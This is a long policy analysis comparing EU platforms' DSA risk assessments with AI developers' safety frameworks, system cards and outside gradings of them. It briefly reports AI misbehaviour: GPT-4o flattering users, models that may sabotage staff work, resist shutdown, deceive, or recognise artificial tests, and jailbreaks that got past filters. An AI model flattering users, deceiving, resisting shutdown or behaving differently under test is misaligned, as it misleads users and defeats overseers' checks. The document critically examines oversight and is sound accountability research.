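Stripchat was also the only service in the 2025 audits with a fully positive overall opinion. The audit and the Commission's investigation may have covered different periods, and the Commission could still drop its finding. If it confirms the finding for an assessment that the auditor approved, the case will show how much an auditor can miss while still giving a positive opinion. Aylo, which owns Pornhub, stressed in a statement to The Star that these were "preliminary findings, not a final decision" (*Pornhub, Stripchat, XNXX,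 XVideos charged with breaching EU tech rules, risk fines*, 2026).

### Cases on other grounds

The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025 for breaking the DSA's transparency rules, including those on its advertising archive. The decision, which X has appealed, didn't settle whether X had assessed its risks properly.

AliExpress, another marketplace, avoided a fine on several points by offering commitments, which the Commission made binding in June 2025. The European Commission's *Commission makes AliExpress’ commitments under the Digital Services Act binding* (2025) says they cover hidden links to forbidden products, the affiliate programme and complaint handling, among other matters. A trustee monitors whether AliExpress keeps them. On the day it made the commitments binding, the Commission also preliminarily found that AliExpress had failed to assess and reduce the risk of illegal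 products, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission accepts commitments offered by AliExpress under the Digital Services Act*. Jahangir described that part of the case as still active in May 2026.

| Company | Subject | Kind of finding | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temu, May 2026 | Risk assessment | Final, under appeal | €200 million |
| Temu, November 2026 | Safeguards | Preliminary | None |
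| Meta, April 2026 | Assessment and safeguards for under-13s | Preliminary | None |
| Four pornography sites, March 2026 | Assessment and safeguards for minors | Preliminary | None |
| AliExpress, June 2025 | Assessment and safeguards for illegal products | Preliminary | None |
| AliExpress, June 2025 | Complaints, advertising, affiliates and other matters | Binding commitments | None |
| X, December 2025 | Transparency | Final, under appeal | €120 million |

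Temu's 2024 report is therefore the only assessment in the table that the Commission has found inadequate in a final decision. BEUC, which campaigns on the subject, argues that Shein, AliExpress and Amazon also fail to take proper measures against illegal products. It may be right, but the Commission has not reached a final decision on that question for any of the three.

### What authorities can do about AI developers' statements

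The Commission has comparable but much newer powers over advanced AI models. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models through its AI Office. It can demand documents, including the full version of a safety report published only in summary. If the documents aren't enough, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, using the developer's interface or even the model's source code.

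The Commission can also require a developer to reduce a serious systemic risk, or to restrict or withdraw a model. A developer that supplies misleading information or refuses access for an evaluation risks the same maximum fine as one that breaks the main rules. The Commission therefore has more power than METR had at Anthropic, which could refuse METR's requests. But enforcement may be too slow. If the AI Office had opened a case on its first day and took as long as the Commission took with Temu, it would reach a decision around March 2028. By then the developer would probably have replaced the model several times.

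Only California's Attorney General can sue under the state's SB 53. The law prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and about how a large developer follows its own framework. It exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. A developer could therefore be liable for claiming to have run a safety test that never took place, but would not usually be liable for running one that later proves too weak.

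One early dispute shows how much a framework's wording matters. In February 2026, as Fortune reported, a watchdog group called the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 with its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated the model as reaching its High level for cybersecurity, and the group argued that OpenAI's framework therefore required safeguards against misalignment that the company had not put in place. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also act on their own over long periods. It said it was confident it had complied with the law.

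The two sides in that dispute disagreed about what OpenAI had promised, which laboratory tests couldn't resolve. A court would have to interpret a document that OpenAI wrote and can change. The Midas Project can complain, but it can't bring the case itself.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has used a broader and older power to act against unfair or deceptive business practices, whether or not a special AI law applies. In October 2026 the agency confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. According to Axios, Anthropic warned that the investigation could be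 expensive and lead to changes in how the company designs its models.

These demands for evidence don't mean that either company deceived anyone. To prove deception, the FTC would have to show that a company made a claim likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that mattered to their choices. Vague praise for a product's safety seldom meets that standard. Under its general powers, the agency usually can't fine a company for a first deception. It must first obtain an order, and can then seek fines if the company violates it.

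Precise claims are easier to refute. In 2025 the FTC acted against Workado, which had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. The agency said independent testing had found the detector only 53% accurate on general-purpose text, not much better than chance. Workado agreed to an order that prohibits such claims without reliable evidence. As in the Temu case, an outside test of a product anyone could obtain contradicted the company's claim about it, though this claim concerned accuracy rather than safety.

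### What could serve as a test purchase for an AI model

A regulator could open ordinary accounts with an AI service and send the requests that the developer says its model refuses. Suppose a developer claims that its filters stop 99% of a certain kind of attack. If the claim is true, about five of 500 such attempts should succeed. If 40 succeed, the difference could not plausibly be due to chance. For the test to be fair, the regulator would need to use the kind of attack the developer's claim covers.

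Regulators need to test from an account that the company doesn't recognise, because a developer could apply stricter settings to a known tester. The model may also recognise an artificial test. Because developers change their services often, a regulator that finds a fault should record the date, the model's version and the full exchange. Otherwise, the company can reply that the fault no longer exists.

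Some safety claims suit this method much better than others.

| Developer's claim | Possible outside test | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The model refuses to help with ordinary crimes | Send requests from anonymous accounts | The requests must match the developer's claim |
| An image tool won't undress real people | Try it with photos of adults who have agreed | Testing with images of children may itself be a crime |
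| The chatbot responds safely to a teenager in distress | Simulate conversations | A short test can't measure dependence that grows over months |
| The model can't give substantial help with a novel biological weapon | Test harmless related tasks | Nobody can safely attempt the real task |
| A model that only staff use is unlikely to sabotage their work | None without the company's cooperation | Outsiders can't obtain the model |
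| The company followed its safety framework | None from a customer account | The evidence is in internal records |

The first three rows cover much of the harm the DSA asks platforms to assess. AI Forensics had already done something close to a test purchase when its researchers produced explicit images with Grok. These tests need little money or access and have a reasonably clear standard for failure.

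With a customer's account, a regulator can test whether a model's filters block help with biological weapons, but not what the model could do if the filters failed or someone stole the model. To test that, the regulator would need a version without the filters, which a developer should not sell to the public. The AI Office can demand access to such a version.

Outsiders can't check claims about sabotage by internal models or the acceleration of AI research by buying a product and testing it. METR could question Anthropic's public estimate of the acceleration only because it had seen the private version of the report. Loss of control is also hard to test for because the worst outcome has never happened. A bench test can show whether a charger overheats, but a model that behaves well in every test may still behave badly in a situation nobody thought to create.

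Regulators can approach some of these risks as the Commission did with customs data, by collecting records of many events they didn't arrange. The AI Act and SB 53 both require reports of serious incidents. The comparison is imperfect because customs officers open parcels without asking the seller, whereas a developer must notice an incident and decide that it is serious enough to report. SB 53 also protects certain employees who warn the authorities about catastrophic risks, which gives California a source of information that doesn't depend on the company's judgement.

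## Whether reports improve from one year to the next

Platforms repeat their risk assessments every year, which gives them regular chances to correct what auditors and critics found wrong. Temu invoked this chance to improve when it stressed that its fine concerned a first attempt. Three rounds of reports are now public, which allows a rough test of whether they improve. The test is rough because many companies were still changing their categories, data and methods in the second round, as Bernard noted, and because a passage that is new to a report may describe something the platform has done for years.

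### Elections and public debate in the first two rounds

Liberties and EPD compared the reports published in late 2024 with those of November 2025. They looked only at risks to elections and to civic discourse, the public debate in which people form their political views. They used four benchmarks:

- whether the company analyses how its own design, such as its ranking of posts or its payments to creators, contributes to harm;
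- whether it treats civic discourse as something that continues between elections, with problems such as polarisation and the silencing of minorities;
- whether outsiders could judge from the report if the safeguards work;
- whether it explains who does the work and what difference outside advice made.

They graded the second round on each benchmark, from 1 (very weak) to 5 (very strong).

| Company | Own design | Breadth of civic discourse | Evidence on safeguards | Governance and outside advice |
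|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Google | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| LinkedIn | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| TikTok | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| X | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

No company scored above 3 ("limited") on anything, and none scored above 2 for evidence that its safeguards work. The companies listed many safeguards but gave no baseline, no measured outcome and no reason for choosing one safeguard over another. LinkedIn considered whether its design might make harm worse but largely concluded that its professional character protected it. TikTok described its recommender system more clearly than most and admitted that content can spread very fast, but it disclosed no negative finding about the system.

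X's grades were as good as Google's and LinkedIn's, although campaigners had called its first report "strikingly limited". Liberties and EPD liked the later report's clear structure. X also acknowledged more openly than its peers that fear can stop people from speaking and that users may see mostly views they already share. The grades measure how well a company writes about such risks, so a company that manages them badly can still score well.

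Liberties and EPD concluded that the second round was "a consolidation rather than a step in a learning process". Their comments on the individual reports support this better than their grades do. They didn't grade the first round, describing it only in prose as poor on all four benchmarks, and they left LinkedIn out of it, so the grades can't show how reports changed between years. They also don't explain what separates a 2 from a 3. A firmer test would mix the reports from both years, hide the dates and have several people grade them. Both organisations campaign on these issues. They examined only part of one of the DSA's four risk areas, so companies may have improved elsewhere.

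### Fundamental rights over three rounds

ECNL examined one of those other areas, fundamental rights, in the assessments of 2023 to 2025. Most of the five platforms it reviewed had no separate section on the subject in the first round, but all except YouTube had one by the third. ECNL found the later reports better organised and easier to read, but saw no meaningful improvement in their content. None covered the full range of rights in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. YouTube, for example, treated privacy mainly as the risk of outsiders getting hold of data, and did not assess its own profiling of users for advertising.

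In the third round, more companies acknowledged that moderation can itself harm free expression. These companies already had figures that would have helped them examine this, but neither YouTube nor TikTok seriously discussed its reversals in its risk assessment. In the first half of 2025, YouTube received 483,750 user complaints about its moderation and reversed 247,357 decisions, or 51%. TikTok restored about 1.3 million items after about 3 million complaints, or 43%, while reporting that its automated moderation was more than 98% accurate. Both of TikTok's figures could be true, since people mostly appeal against decisions they think are wrong. If TikTok had removed 100 million items with 98% accuracy, it would have made two million mistakes.

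According to ECNL, none of the platforms addressed critical research by Amnesty, the Polish Panoptykon Foundation, and Liberties and EPD that appeared during the assessment periods. The companies may have had good answers, but a company that was learning from its critics would have given them. ECNL is an advocacy group too, and it judged the reports against its own recommendations, but any reader can confirm that a report doesn't mention a study.

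### The regulators' yearly reports

Companies might improve their assessments faster if regulators told them what a good one contains. The DSA requires the European Board for Digital Services, together with the Commission, to publish a yearly report on the most prominent and recurrent systemic risks and on best practices for reducing them. The first report came out on 18 November 2025, just before the companies released their second round of assessments and too late to influence them. The second followed on 1 July 2026.

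In the first report, the regulators summarised what platforms, researchers and civil society had written about risks and safeguards. They declined to give guidance, to judge whether any company complied with the law, or to call any practice the best or even good. Some readers still treated the summary as a verdict. Agence Europe reported in the headline of *Commission identifies “massive risks” on online platforms* that the Commission considers the platforms' management "generally effective". Liberties and EPD feared that companies would take the regulators' restraint to mean that small procedural changes were enough.

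Politics may explain some of the caution. Scott (2025), in *Assessing What an EU Report Says About Systemic Risks*, notes that while the US government was likening the DSA to censorship, the regulators repeatedly presented the law as protecting free speech. He considers this a deliberate rebuttal.

Watolla, of the Humboldt Institute in Berlin, criticises the regulators for summarising risks that the law requires them to assess. They didn't establish which risks were most common, how these risks varied between countries or which safeguards worked, and readers couldn't trace most statements to a source. This criticism is fair, and the regulators concede much of it in their disclaimers.

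Another of Watolla's criticisms rests on a misreading. She writes that the Board covered only risks that had already materialised and so neglected foreseeable ones. She cites the Board's statement that its chapter "does not present an overview of risks that would have materialised", which means the reverse. The second report repeats the statement after explaining that a risk of harm differs from harm that has occurred. The Board therefore left out actual harms, which is also a gap because companies must assess both actual and foreseeable effects under the DSA. ECNL found the same gap in the reports for Facebook and Instagram, where Meta described how moderation errors "can manifest" but not the extent to which they had.

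The second report goes somewhat further. The European Board for Digital Services (2026) now groups safeguards by type of service, such as marketplaces or pornography sites, as Watolla had suggested in April. It writes that recommender systems built to hold people's attention may lead to addiction-like behaviour "even in the absence of harmful content". It also warns that a safeguard may be widely used simply because it is cheap or easy to introduce. It gives screen-time tools as an example of a measure that companies list even though it is unclear whether it works.

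The regulators again held back on the main points, explaining that the DSA is still at an early stage. To illustrate risks to well-being, they quote the fashion retailer Zalando, which wrote that its algorithms can create a feedback loop that keeps showing people the same beauty standards. They also quote Meta's entry for Instagram, on posts and adverts that promote suicide, self-injury or eating disorders. Zalando examines its own algorithms more closely than Meta does in these passages, but the regulators don't compare the two.

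One good reason for caution in the report is that the Commission, which helps to write it, also brings cases against the companies. A company could quote the report's praise for a safeguard as a defence. However, the Commission has been much more specific about one subject, the protection of children.

### The guidelines on protecting minors

The Commission adopted its guidelines on minors on 14 July 2025. They concern Article 28, which sets a separate duty for platforms that children can use. They recommend, for example, that minors' accounts be private by default. Companies don't have to follow them, but the Commission uses them as its benchmark when it enforces that article. The guidelines came out while companies were working on their 2025 assessments. According to Bernard, LinkedIn pointed out the timing and argued that it needed fewer protections because it isn't really a platform for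 children.

Scott and Jahangir report that most companies in the 2026 round compared their child protection measures with the guidelines. This is the clearest change between any two rounds, but its substance varies by company.

Snapchat added to its list the risks that children under 13 get access to the platform and that criminals recruit children through it. This is a substantive change because the DSA requires a company to adopt safeguards against the risks it identifies. Meta wrote that it had "fully integrated" the guidelines, but a reader can't check this without knowing what Meta changed in response to each recommendation. The Commission's preliminary findings about under-13s on Facebook and Instagram predate Meta's report, so they don't show that the claim is false, but they are a good reason to ask for details. Pornhub still refused site-wide age checks, so the guidelines did not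 change what it did.

Regulators can use the same standard when they bring cases. In July 2026 the Commission accused TikTok of failing to meet the DSA's safety requirements for minors, according to MediaPost's *TikTok Safety Policies For Minors Violate Digital Services Act* (2026). A company that merely cites the guidelines takes a risk, because it has told the Commission which standard it claims to meet.

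The Commission has had guidelines on elections since the spring of 2024, yet Liberties and EPD found so little progress on this subject. The companies wrote a great deal about disinformation during election campaigns and little about public debate at other times. Guidelines seem to influence which subjects companies cover more than how much evidence they provide, and the election guidelines may even have encouraged the narrow focus. After its meeting in November 2026, the European Board for Digital Services (2026) expected the Commission to adopt revised election guidelines before the end of the year, which would provide another test of their influence.

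Even without official guidelines, companies also add subjects to their reports when a problem becomes hard to ignore. Bernard found surprisingly little new material on generative AI in the 2025 reports, except in Google's. A year later, Scott and Jahangir found that companies discussed generative AI under every kind of harm. AliExpress, for example, wrote that AI had made fake reviews harder to detect. The Commission, which issued preliminary findings against AliExpress in June 2025, has since fined the company €550 million over illegal, unsafe or counterfeit products.

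### How American companies reworded their reports in 2025

Some of the changes between the first two rounds had little to do with European criticism. After Donald Trump won the US presidential election in November 2024, several American platforms relaxed their rules on hate speech and misinformation. Bernard compared these platforms' next risk assessments with their previous ones.

| Company | Earlier report | 2025 report |
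|---|---|---|
| Meta | A risk called "hate speech" | "Hateful conduct", with a defence of the looser rules |
| Meta | A separate section on disinformation | Part of a section on coordinated fake accounts |
| Google | "Misinformation" and "disinformation" | "Misleading information" |
| Google | "Authoritative sources" | "High-quality sources" |
| LinkedIn | A policy against contradicting major health bodies on vaccines | Not discussed in the main text |

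Meta disclosed that it had changed its rules. It claimed to have assessed the risks beforehand and adopted suitable safeguards, but it didn't publish enough data for anyone to check these claims. Google did not mention that YouTube had removed gender identity from its hate speech policy, and LinkedIn did not mention that it had dropped its ban on misgendering trans people. These omissions matter more than the new vocabulary, because a change in the rules can change the risk.

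YouTube removed one-fourth as many comments for hate speech in the first quarter of 2025 as in the second quarter of 2024, while its removals of videos for hate speech rose modestly. The drop in comment removals could reflect looser enforcement or fewer hateful comments, and a good risk assessment would have explained which.

Political pressure is a plausible cause of the rewording, but the changes varied by platform. X kept closely to its previous text, which already reflected its owner's views. TikTok added gender identity to its list of hate speech categories and wrote more about fact-checking, even though its American business depended on the US government's goodwill. Bernard also doubts that American officials read these reports. He cautions that a company may cut a passage to save space, to draw less attention to a subject or because it has stopped doing what the passage described.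 The DSA doesn't require companies to explain why they cut a passage.

### What AI developers changed in their safety frameworks

A safety framework consists largely of promises, so a new version can be more detailed than the old one and still commit the company to less. The table separates changes in detail from changes in commitments for some of the main revisions.

| Revision | Detail added | Promise loosened |
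|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Capability thresholds defined separately from the safeguards they trigger | Up to six months between full rounds of tests, instead of three |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Recommended security levels for each threshold; an approach to deceptive models | Adoption may depend on whether other developers do the same |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Criteria for choosing which dangers to track | Persuasion no longer tracked; safeguards may change if a rival releases a dangerous model without them |
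| Anthropic, May 2025 | A more precise scope for its stricter security standard | Some insiders no longer among the thieves it must stop |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | A threshold for harmful manipulation; more on models that resist shutdown | No comparable change |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Regular risk reports; a public roadmap of safety goals | No unilateral commitment to pause |

A looser promise doesn't always mean more danger, since a thorough test every six months may be more useful than a hurried one every three. OpenAI's clause about rivals also requires it, before lowering a safeguard, to confirm that the risks have really changed, announce the adjustment publicly and conclude that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. But OpenAI makes these judgements itself, at a moment when it has a commercial reason to keep up with them.

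The timing of a revision can be as informative as its content. Anthropic narrowed its security standard eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, the first model held to that standard. The new version no longer required protection against insiders who already had access to the systems that handle a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Such people are very hard to stop, so the old requirement may have been unrealistic. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research still objected that a company shouldn't weaken a standard at the last minute in order to meet it.

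Readers also can't rely on a company's own list of changes. Former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler pointed out that the company's 2025 revision of its framework no longer generally required tests of fine-tuned models, which have had extra training for a particular purpose. OpenAI's list of changes didn't mention this. Comparing the full texts is the only safe method, and it works better for frameworks than for platforms' reports because frameworks are short and keep much of their structure between versions.

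California's SB 53 makes it somewhat easier to track changes in AI developers' safety documents. A large developer that materially changes its safety framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The justification can be weak, but the developer has to give some reason for dropping a promise, whereas a platform can drop a passage from its risk assessment without explanation.

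### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's first framework, from September 2023, committed the company to pausing training of more powerful models if it could not keep its safeguards at the required level. The commitment had limits, but it did not depend on what other developers did. By October 2024, Anthropic's policy allowed it to lower its requirements if a rival was about to cross a dangerous threshold without comparable safeguards.

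Version 3.0, published in February 2026, removed the commitment. Anthropic now separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and puts many of the strictest safeguards in the second group. According to TIME magazine, it still promises to delay development if its leaders believe both that Anthropic is ahead in the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant.

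Anthropic's main reason was competition. It argued that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace of development and the careful one could no longer do useful safety research. It added that a single company might be unable to meet the highest security requirements without government help, that test results had often been too ambiguous to show whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that governments had been slow to act.

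Chris Painter, METR's policy director, told TIME that the decision was understandable but suggested that society was poorly prepared for the risks. He welcomed the plans for more open reporting, but worried that without fixed thresholds that trigger action, danger could grow gradually without ever prompting a response. In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety organised a harsher statement, which called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Next Web reported that the organisers cited the dropped commitment.

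The argument from competition is serious, since a pause by one company would not stop the others. But Anthropic knew in 2023 that it had competitors, and a promise to pause matters most when a company has strong reasons not to. The remaining commitment is much harder to enforce because it depends on what the company's leaders believe about their lead and about the danger. With access to internal records, an outsider could have checked whether training continued without the required safeguards, but an outsider can hardly prove that Anthropic privately thought it was ahead.

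In return, Anthropic offered new risk reports containing claims that METR has been able to examine, and METR found fault with two of the reports in their first year. Inadequate safeguards could have obliged Anthropic to stop training under the old policy, but now the company can describe the same problem in a risk report and its leaders decide whether to continue.

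## What the platform record predicts for AI documents, and how they score so far

Platforms and AI developers both assess themselves under broadly worded duties, so AI documents may share the faults that reviewers found in three rounds of platform reports. Several research groups have graded AI documents, mostly without platforms in mind. Their scores provide a first test of how well the platform record predicts faults in AI documents.

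### Five predictions

| Prediction | Results that would confirm it | Results that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| AI documents describe procedures better than outcomes | High scores for policies and decision rules, low scores for data on what happened | Equal or higher scores for data on what happened |
| They cover misuse by outsiders better than harm from the developer's own choices | Concrete measures against misuse, but only intentions for the rest | Equally concrete measures for both, or published measurements of what a training or release decision did |
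| They list safeguards without measuring their effect | Many companies name safeguards and few publish tests of them | Most companies that name a safeguard also publish a test of it |
| Outside reviewers avoid the contested judgement | Reviewers check procedures, or give no conclusion on disputed points | Reviewers state whether a risk is acceptable or a claim correct, and explain why |
| Documents improve mainly where a specific standard exists | Gains on the subjects that a standard covers, and few elsewhere | Similar gains everywhere, or none on the subjects covered |

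A score alone doesn't show whether a prediction is right, because an AI document may share a fault with the platforms' reports for a different reason. For instance, the fault may arise because nobody yet knows how to measure the danger.

### How researchers have graded AI documents

Early model cards had gaps. In 2024 Liang and colleagues analysed about 32,000 cards on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Developers filled in the section on training most often, and the sections on evaluation, limitations and environmental impact least often. Anyone can post a model on the site, so we can infer little from this about the leading companies' system cards.

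*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) graded 13 companies on what they disclose about their main model and how they run their business. A company earned one point for each of 100 indicators it met. Two people scored every indicator separately and agreed 89.4% of the time. Seven companies prepared their own reports, and the researchers compiled reports for the other six. All 13 could respond before the scores became final, which added almost ten points on average. A score therefore partly reflects how much work a company put into responding.

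*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed study of safety frameworks. It grades 12 companies' frameworks from 0% to 100% on each of 65 criteria, adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A firm promise scores higher than a statement that the company "may" do something. The researchers work for SaferAI, a research organisation that helped write the framework of the Emirati company G42, which came third. They disclose this and publish their reasons for every score so that others can check the grading. Six more companies had promised a framework at the Seoul summit but had not published one, so even these low scores describe the more cooperative companies.

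Seven experts graded nine companies in six areas for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), using evidence up to 3 June 2026. They considered company conduct as well as documents. Each expert decided how to weigh the evidence, and the Institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so nobody else can repeat the grading. The Institute also campaigns for tighter control of advanced AI.

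| What the researchers graded | Sample | Criteria | Highest | Middle | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public disclosures | 13 companies | 100 | 95 points (IBM) | Average of 41 | 14 points (Midjourney and xAI) |
| Safety frameworks | 12 companies | 65 | 34% (Anthropic) | Median of 18% | 8% (Cohere) |
| Safety practice overall | 9 companies | 37 | C+ (Anthropic) | Median of D- | F (xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral) |

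The narrower *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), by McCaslin and colleagues, proposes a standard for reporting tests of a model's chemical and biological abilities. Its 28 criteria are meant to give outside experts enough information to judge how good a test was. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares three developers' reports from spring 2025 with the standard. The reports predate the standard, so they can serve as a baseline for later reports but can't show whether it has changed anything.

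The rankings depend on what the researchers graded. Meta's framework scored slightly higher than Google DeepMind's (21% to 20%) because it described threat scenarios more explicitly and used fewer words like "may". Google DeepMind ranked higher in the Future of Life Institute's index, which also counts research and conduct, with a C to Meta's D+. The framework scores predate Anthropic's February 2026 revision of its framework.

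### Procedures and outcomes

The disclosure scores fit the first prediction well. On average, companies earned 69% of the available points for their acceptable-use policies and 67% for their rules on how the model should behave. They earned only 29% for information about who uses the model and in which products, and 25% for data on how much people use it and for what. Every company explained which uses it forbids, but none published detailed figures on how much people used its main model. Platforms also described their rules at length but gave few figures on what those rules achieved.

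Frameworks fit the prediction less well, because they are weak on procedure too. The median score for governance, which includes who makes decisions and who checks them, was 20%, compared with 16% for identifying risks, 17% for analysing them and 21% for treating them. Ten of the 12 companies did reasonably well at explaining how they decide whether to develop or release a model. But seven scored zero for internal audit, and only G42 described a management committee for risk in any detail. Large platforms have more procedure to write about, partly because the DSA requires them to set up independent compliance bodies, as Peers notes.

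A framework also can't contain outcomes, because the company writes it in advance. Outcomes belong in system cards, and 12 of the 13 companies in the transparency index published test results on their model's abilities. The prediction should therefore be narrowed to say that AI developers publish a good deal about what their models can do in tests before release and very little about what happens afterwards. Developers could publish more, as Anthropic has done with an analysis of a million consumer conversations and studies of the work people do with its model. If several other companies did the same and included harmful conversations, the narrower prediction would also be wrong.

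### Misuse and the developer's own choices

Platforms wrote mainly about people who misuse their services, but the leading AI developers also name their own models as a possible source of disaster. The second prediction therefore already fails as a claim about which risks developers name. It is much more accurate about what they plan to do about those risks.

Stelling and colleagues scored three kinds of protection separately. The best company earned 74% for security against the theft of its models and 40% for safeguards against misuse, but only 30% for measures against loss of control, where the median was 6%. Google DeepMind declined to state how much risk from misaligned models it would accept, because it considered its thresholds for that risk exploratory. xAI set a limit for misuse (more than a hundred deaths or $1 billion in damage) but none for loss of control. The Future of Life Institute's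 reviewers found the same weakness. Their best grade for plans to keep very advanced AI under control was D+, and six of the nine companies got an F.

It would be unfair to blame all of this on evasion. Companies can borrow security measures from decades of experience with ordinary computer systems, but nobody has a proven method for controlling a model that resists control. X did not have that excuse for writing so little about its recommender system, because it already knew how to run experiments on its own product.

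The choice of training data is a better test, because every developer knows a good deal about its data and could document it today. Yet eight of the 13 companies in the transparency index earned none of the five points for describing that data, including its size and languages. IBM earned all five, so disclosure is possible. Wan and colleagues point out that companies facing copyright lawsuits have a reason to withhold this information. Their failure to describe the data is much closer to the platforms' silence about their own design, although an undisclosed dataset isn't necessarily harmful.

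Companies also do little to look for harms that aren't yet on their lists. Nine of the 12 frameworks scored zero for a process to find unknown risks, and the other three scored no more than 10%. OpenAI's original framework included a team effort to identify new categories of risk as they emerged, but the current version does not. Without such a process, a developer is likely to miss problems like GPT-4o's flattery of its users.

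Google disclosed what happened when training penalised a model's written reasoning. This disclosure counts against the prediction because it included a measurement of the harm done by a training choice. A few more like it, from several developers and about models that people use, would be enough to reject the prediction.

### Safeguards listed and safeguards measured

The third prediction has the clearest evidence. The table shows how many of the 13 companies in the transparency index disclosed each kind of information.

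| Disclosure | Companies |
|---|---|
| Test results on the model's abilities | 12 |
| The risks the company considered | 9 |
| The safeguards it built into the model | 8 |
| Which safeguard addresses which risk | 5 |
| Test results on risks, published at release | 4 |
| How well the safeguards work | 3 |
| Enough detail for others to repeat the safeguard tests | 0 |

Eight companies listed their safeguards, but only Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI reported how well those safeguards work. Wan and colleagues offer a plausible reason why the first row differs from the later ones. Good capability results help sell a model, whereas risk results may help someone sue the company. Platforms face much the same incentives.

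The prediction holds for the AI industry as a whole but not for two of its leaders, Anthropic and OpenAI. When Liberties and EPD graded the platforms' evidence on safeguards, no company scored above 2 out of 5. Anthropic and OpenAI publish measurements that most platforms don't, so a reader shouldn't assume that their system cards also have weak evidence on safeguards.

Even these two companies don't say in advance what result would be good enough, so once they see the result, they can choose a standard that it meets. No framework scored above 10% for setting a measurable target for safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum jailbreak success rate of 1%. In Anthropic's automated test in early 2025, 4.4% of jailbreaks got past its filters, but its framework set no limit to judge that result against.

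Wider use of *STREAM (ChemBio)* would not solve this problem. The standard covers tests of what a model can do, not tests of its safeguards, so a developer could meet all 28 criteria without publishing anything about whether its filters work.

A later edition of the transparency index would refute the prediction if it found that most companies that list safeguards also report their effect. With the same eight companies, that would mean at least five, up from three.

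### Reviewers and the contested judgement

Many platform auditors checked whether a company had followed a procedure and gave no opinion on duties under investigation. METR, by contrast, estimated how fast Anthropic's research was accelerating and criticised the wording of the company's risk report. This is strong evidence against the fourth prediction, but METR is a research organisation that took no fee and set out to answer a scientific question.

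A paid reviewer with a narrower task may behave more like the platforms' auditors. In the version of its policy that Stelling and colleagues graded, Anthropic promised an outside review about once a year, limited to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Such a reviewer could confirm that Anthropic had written every required report without checking whether the reports were right. OpenAI promised outside audits of its security but not of whether it follows its framework. G42 promised yearly external audits of compliance, which earned it 90% on that criterion, the highest score of the 12.

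None of the 12 frameworks promised to let outside evaluators write and publish their findings without interference. Anthropic has since improved its practice by agreeing not to veto METR's reports, and frameworks written since then may score above zero on this point.

The graders also avoid some contested judgements. Stelling and colleagues check whether a framework contains a commitment but admit they can't tell whether the commitment is good. A company could define its thresholds clearly, set them too high to catch a dangerous model and still score well. Wan and colleagues grade disclosure, so a company could earn a point for clearly reporting a poor result. Both choices make the scores easier to check, and many auditors prefer to assess procedure for the same reason. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers do judge whether a company's measures are adequate, and called the industry's efforts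 to keep control of advanced AI "entirely inadequate". But readers can't see how each expert weighed the evidence behind the grades.

The prediction should therefore apply only to reviewers a company hires to check compliance. If Anthropic's compliance reviewer reports only that the paperwork is complete, that would confirm the prediction. A hired reviewer who found a threshold too high or a safeguard too weak, as FTI Consulting did with X's safeguards, would count against it.

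### Specific standards

The Commission's guidelines on minors changed what platforms wrote about children, which suggests that documents improve when someone specifies what they should contain. The transparency index seems to support this. Its average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, within about half a year and on the same 100 indicators. For the 2024 edition, companies could answer each question directly, and they published new information on an average of 16.6 indicators.

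In 2025 the researchers kept only nine indicators unchanged and wrote 55 new ones, and the average score fell to 41. The questions were harder and the sample included new companies such as xAI and DeepSeek, so the fall doesn't prove that companies became more secretive. One would also expect a fall if companies had learned to answer the old questions. But some disclosures did disappear. AI21 Labs, one of the highest scorers, stopped publishing the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training, which it had reported a year earlier. Only seven of the 23 companies that the researchers contacted agreed to submit a report, compared with 14 of 19 in 2024.

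Google DeepMind's September 2025 revision of its framework provides a more precise test, because an outside standard covered some of its subjects but not others. The EU's Code of Practice requires companies that sign it to assess harmful manipulation, and Google DeepMind added a threshold for it, a change that Wan and colleagues link directly to the Code. The revision dropped no promise as prominent as the pause commitment Anthropic later removed, but Stelling and colleagues found that several passages had become vaguer.

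| Subject | Earlier version | September 2025 version |
|---|---|---|
| Faster AI research | Acceleration of, for example, twice the 2020–2024 rate | "Substantially accelerating from historical rates" |
| Updates to the safety argument | The company will make them | The company may make them if it considers them necessary |
| Who reviews decisions | Three named councils | An "appropriate governance function" |
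| Competitors | No provision | The company may consider how much risk it adds compared with them |

The change in the first row makes it harder to show that Google DeepMind has crossed its own threshold. xAI also weakened a commitment in its revision a month earlier. It had committed to outside testing of its safeguards in its February draft, but in the August version it said only that it "may" give outside testers more information.

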